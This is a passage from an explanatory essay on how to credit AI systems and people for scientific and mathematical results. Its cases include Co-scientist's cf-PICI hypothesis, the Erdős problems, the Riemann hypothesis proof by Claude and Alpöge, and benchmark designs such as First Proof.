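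Co-scientist had also received a page of background and two papers. One was the Penadés group's 2023 paper on cf-PICIs, and its title states that these elements steal phage tails to spread. Michael Le Page pointed this out in *New Scientist* in March 2025. In 2023 the researchers believed that the elements took tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the shells can also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés told Le Page that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

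The hypothesis can be broken into steps according to where each was available.

| Step | Where the system could get it |
|---|---|
| Cf-PICIs build their own shells and use phage tails | The 2023 paper |
| The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter | Textbooks |
| Something peculiar to cf-PICIs explains their wide range | The wording of the question |
| Cf-PICIs can use tails from phages of other species | Not published |

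Co-scientist contributed the last step. That step may have been hard, since experts took years to reach it. Or, as Le Page roughly explained it, the step may have been easy for anyone who did not share the experts' assumption about where the tails came from. One success isn't enough to tell which. Repeating the test without the 2023 paper, and again without the words "but not other types", would show how much each had helped.

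Co-scientist also proposed four other hypotheses, and Penadés thought they all made sense. A random ranking would have had a one-in-five chance of putting the right one first, so Co-scientist's ranking is only modest evidence of good judgement. The system's reviewing agent listed several observations in favour of a different mechanism, in which bacteria shed small bubbles of membrane that carry the elements. Penadés's group could tell which hypothesis was right because it had already done the experiments. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis worth testing for a discovery.

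Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports the researchers' view that such systems can speed up human insight rather than replace it. Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start of the project would have saved years. That is probably true, but a system consulted much earlier would have had less information to use, because the 2023 paper came out of the group's own work on these elements.

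### Open problems that someone had already solved

The Imperial group at least knew that its answer was unpublished. In mathematics, it can be hard to tell whether anyone has already solved a problem. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted the announcement.

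Finding those papers was useful, because unfamiliar terminology often makes old results hard to find. But what Weil had announced as evidence that a model could prove new theorems is evidence that it can search the literature.

In early 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a Gemini-based system on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and settled 13. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature, while the other five solutions seemed to be new. The researchers also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without any sign that it is doing so.

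A failed search for an earlier proof is better evidence that an AI's proof is new when many experts have worked on the problem, because the solution to an obscure problem may be in a paper that nobody remembers. *Scientific American*'s "An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI" describes a stronger case, in which the AI's method appears to be new for problems of its kind. The mathematician Terence Tao said that the people who had looked at this problem all made "a slight wrong turn at move one". If so, the proof can't have come from their attempts.

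The evidence of independence is stronger still for a famous geometry conjecture by Erdős that an OpenAI model resolved in May 2026. Mathematicians had worked on it for 80 years and would very probably have noticed an earlier solution. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model needed only a straightforward query. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

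When an AI improves on the best known result, nobody has to search for an earlier copy of its answer. Google's AlphaEvolve system tried 67 mathematical problems in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. The 36 matches may be rediscoveries or memories, and we can't determine which from the scores alone.

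### Recording who did what

Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions with no known earlier proof from those where a literature search later found one, and an entry can move from the first group to the second. The record also distinguishes proofs by an AI alone from joint work, literature searches and translations of existing proofs into computer-checkable form.

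Feng and colleagues proposed a scale that gives each result two grades. A letter shows who did the work, with H for mainly human, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous. A number rates the result's importance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark). This keeps an autonomous solution of a minor problem (A1) from being mistaken for an autonomous breakthrough (A4). They also suggested publishing a card with the key prompts and replies, so that readers can check the letter grade.

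The cards matter because the letters are coarse. A result can get a C whether the human partner supplied the main idea or corrected some details. An A also doesn't show who chose the problem, and choosing it may have taken considerable expertise.

Encouragement is hard to place on such a scale. In August 2026 Claude found a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and had subagents download 54 papers to check that nobody had found it already. According to Anthropic, the person working with Claude mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which seem to have helped it overcome its doubts. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the AlphaEvolve project, likewise told Quanta Magazine that positive reinforcement seemed to help.

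These messages contain no mathematics, but they keep an agent working when it might have stopped. An automatic reminder could do the same, as in Lee and Brumley's exploit tests. The human contribution would be close to zero if the reminder worked as well. If it worked less well, the person's timing might have mattered, since someone who urges an agent on after reading its progress also signals that the approach looks promising.

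### The Riemann hypothesis

The debate over credit intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, recall that the announcement set off a dispute over how much people and AI had each contributed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

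Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his announcement, which describes how they divided the work. Alpöge led them towards combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler "toy" setting. He then identified the right situation in which to try the combination on the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

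Alpöge says that tens of Claude's suggestions amazed him, and he gives one example for mathematicians. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million needs a chain of a thousand lifts.

Alpöge also brought years of preparation. As a student, he secretly planned to attack this problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help, according to a passage quoted in *Re* (Borretti, 2026). The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler problem related to the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related OpenAI result on 6 October and ends 41 days later, so another company's AI may also have contributed.

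This looks like a C4 on the scale Feng and colleagues proposed. A person chose the problem and the approach, and Claude did much of the hardest work in carrying it out. This rating relies on one participant's account. He works for the company that makes Claude, which might tempt him to exaggerate Claude's share of the work, though as a mathematician he would give up some of his own credit by doing so.

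Nobody has reported whether Claude could have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance. Anthropic could still test this, because the version of Claude he used was not trained on the finished proof, as later models probably will be. Researchers could run that version without internet access, first with only the statement of the hypothesis and then with Alpöge's two ideas added.

The proof alone can't establish whether the discovery was independent, even though Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files and compiled a census of the published results they use. The census shows which earlier theorems the proof needs, but not whether Alpöge or Claude thought of using them.

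### Exotic spheres and old random numbers

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture states that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it in two ways. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognised one of the proofs as following a research programme that Morrison had helped develop. That proof uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich.

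Mathematicians had published the approach for that proof, Morrison's programme, years earlier. Others could read the same papers and had not completed the proof, so the programme was a hint that left a great deal to do. The other proof uses a different approach, based on objects called monopoles, so the model didn't need Morrison's programme to settle the conjecture, though this proof also builds on earlier mathematics.

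It is harder to tell what OpenAI's staff contributed. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) notes that the six papers name only "OpenAI" as their author. Readers can't tell from that byline who chose the problem, what the prompts contained or how many attempts failed. The number of failed attempts also matters for the results that OpenAI released together in October, which total 706 according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems the company tried.

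A person can contribute as little as the question. When Alpöge announced in July that Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, he thanked a friend "for asking about it", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. Someone still had to choose a conjecture that happened to be false.

In one case, the people involved helped an AI by leaving a theory out of the task. US cryptographic standards from 2000 include unexplained numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency supplied. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known theory, that an employee made them from a joke phrase such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People had searched for the phrase without success. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an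 Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this theory. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

Nobody had published this answer, so Claude can't have remembered it. It also can't be a lucky match, because each seed is 160 bits long. Once someone suspects the right generator, trying the possible times is easy, since a year has only about 31.5 million seconds. Most of the achievement was probably suspecting that generator and reconstructing it.

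The theory about the joke phrase was a false hint that had misled people. Claude may well have known the theory from training, so leaving it out of the prompt didn't guarantee that Claude started without it. Running the same model with the theory in the prompt would show whether it also misleads an AI.

### Tests that fix what could have been known

These cases are hard to judge partly because people reconstruct who did what afterwards. A test can instead fix in advance what the AI could have known. One method is to take a model whose training data ends before a discovery and see whether it can make that discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious version, in which a model trained only on knowledge from before 1911 would try to arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

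Even when a model's training data ends before a discovery, the person writing the prompt knows the answer and can reveal part of it. For example, someone who knows general relativity might ask for a theory in which matter bends space and time, which gives away the central idea. Even a neutral request to reconcile gravity with special relativity identifies a question that few physicists were pursuing at the time. The evaluator can reduce how much the prompt reveals by taking the question from a document written before the discovery.

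The other method is to use questions whose answers are known but unpublished. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research. They posted their proofs in encrypted form and released the key about a week later. When they tested public models beforehand, only two of the ten answers were right. OpenAI then entered an internal model. It estimated that five of the model's answers were probably correct, after outside experts had found a mistake in a sixth.

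OpenAI's researchers said they gave the model no mathematical ideas. But they asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them, and for some questions they chose the best of several attempts. Choosing the best attempt can raise the success rate a lot. A model with a 20% chance of proving a result on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time, but this only helps if someone can recognise the good proof.

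Even when a question is kept secret, some or all of its answer may already be available. The public models got two questions right, and a nearly identical proof for one of them turned out to exist already. An archived page of one organiser's website had a sketch of the proof for a different question, but the models failed to fill in the gaps.

Secrecy also can't remove the subtler hint that somebody has already solved the problem. First Proof's entrants knew that every question had an answer and that the organisers' proofs were about five pages long. Someone working on an open problem doesn't know whether a proof exists, whether they could find it or even whether the statement is true.

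Suppose a model can solve 10 of the 100 problems on a list, with a 5% chance of success per attempt, and can't solve the other 90. A researcher who stops working on each problem after one success or 60 failures will solve about 95% of the solvable ones. This takes about 190 attempts if the researcher knows which 10 are solvable. Otherwise, it takes another 5,400 attempts on the other 90. Knowing which problems are solvable therefore cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about 29, which is nearly 5 bits in the measure used earlier for hints.

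Asking about a problem can itself reveal information about it. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Claude later decided that its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question as evidence that a proof might already exist.

An evaluator could weaken the hint that a proof exists by mixing problems whose solutions are kept secret with open problems and plausible statements known to be false. The agent would have to decide how to divide one budget across the whole list. The score would still come from the solved problems, as in First Proof.
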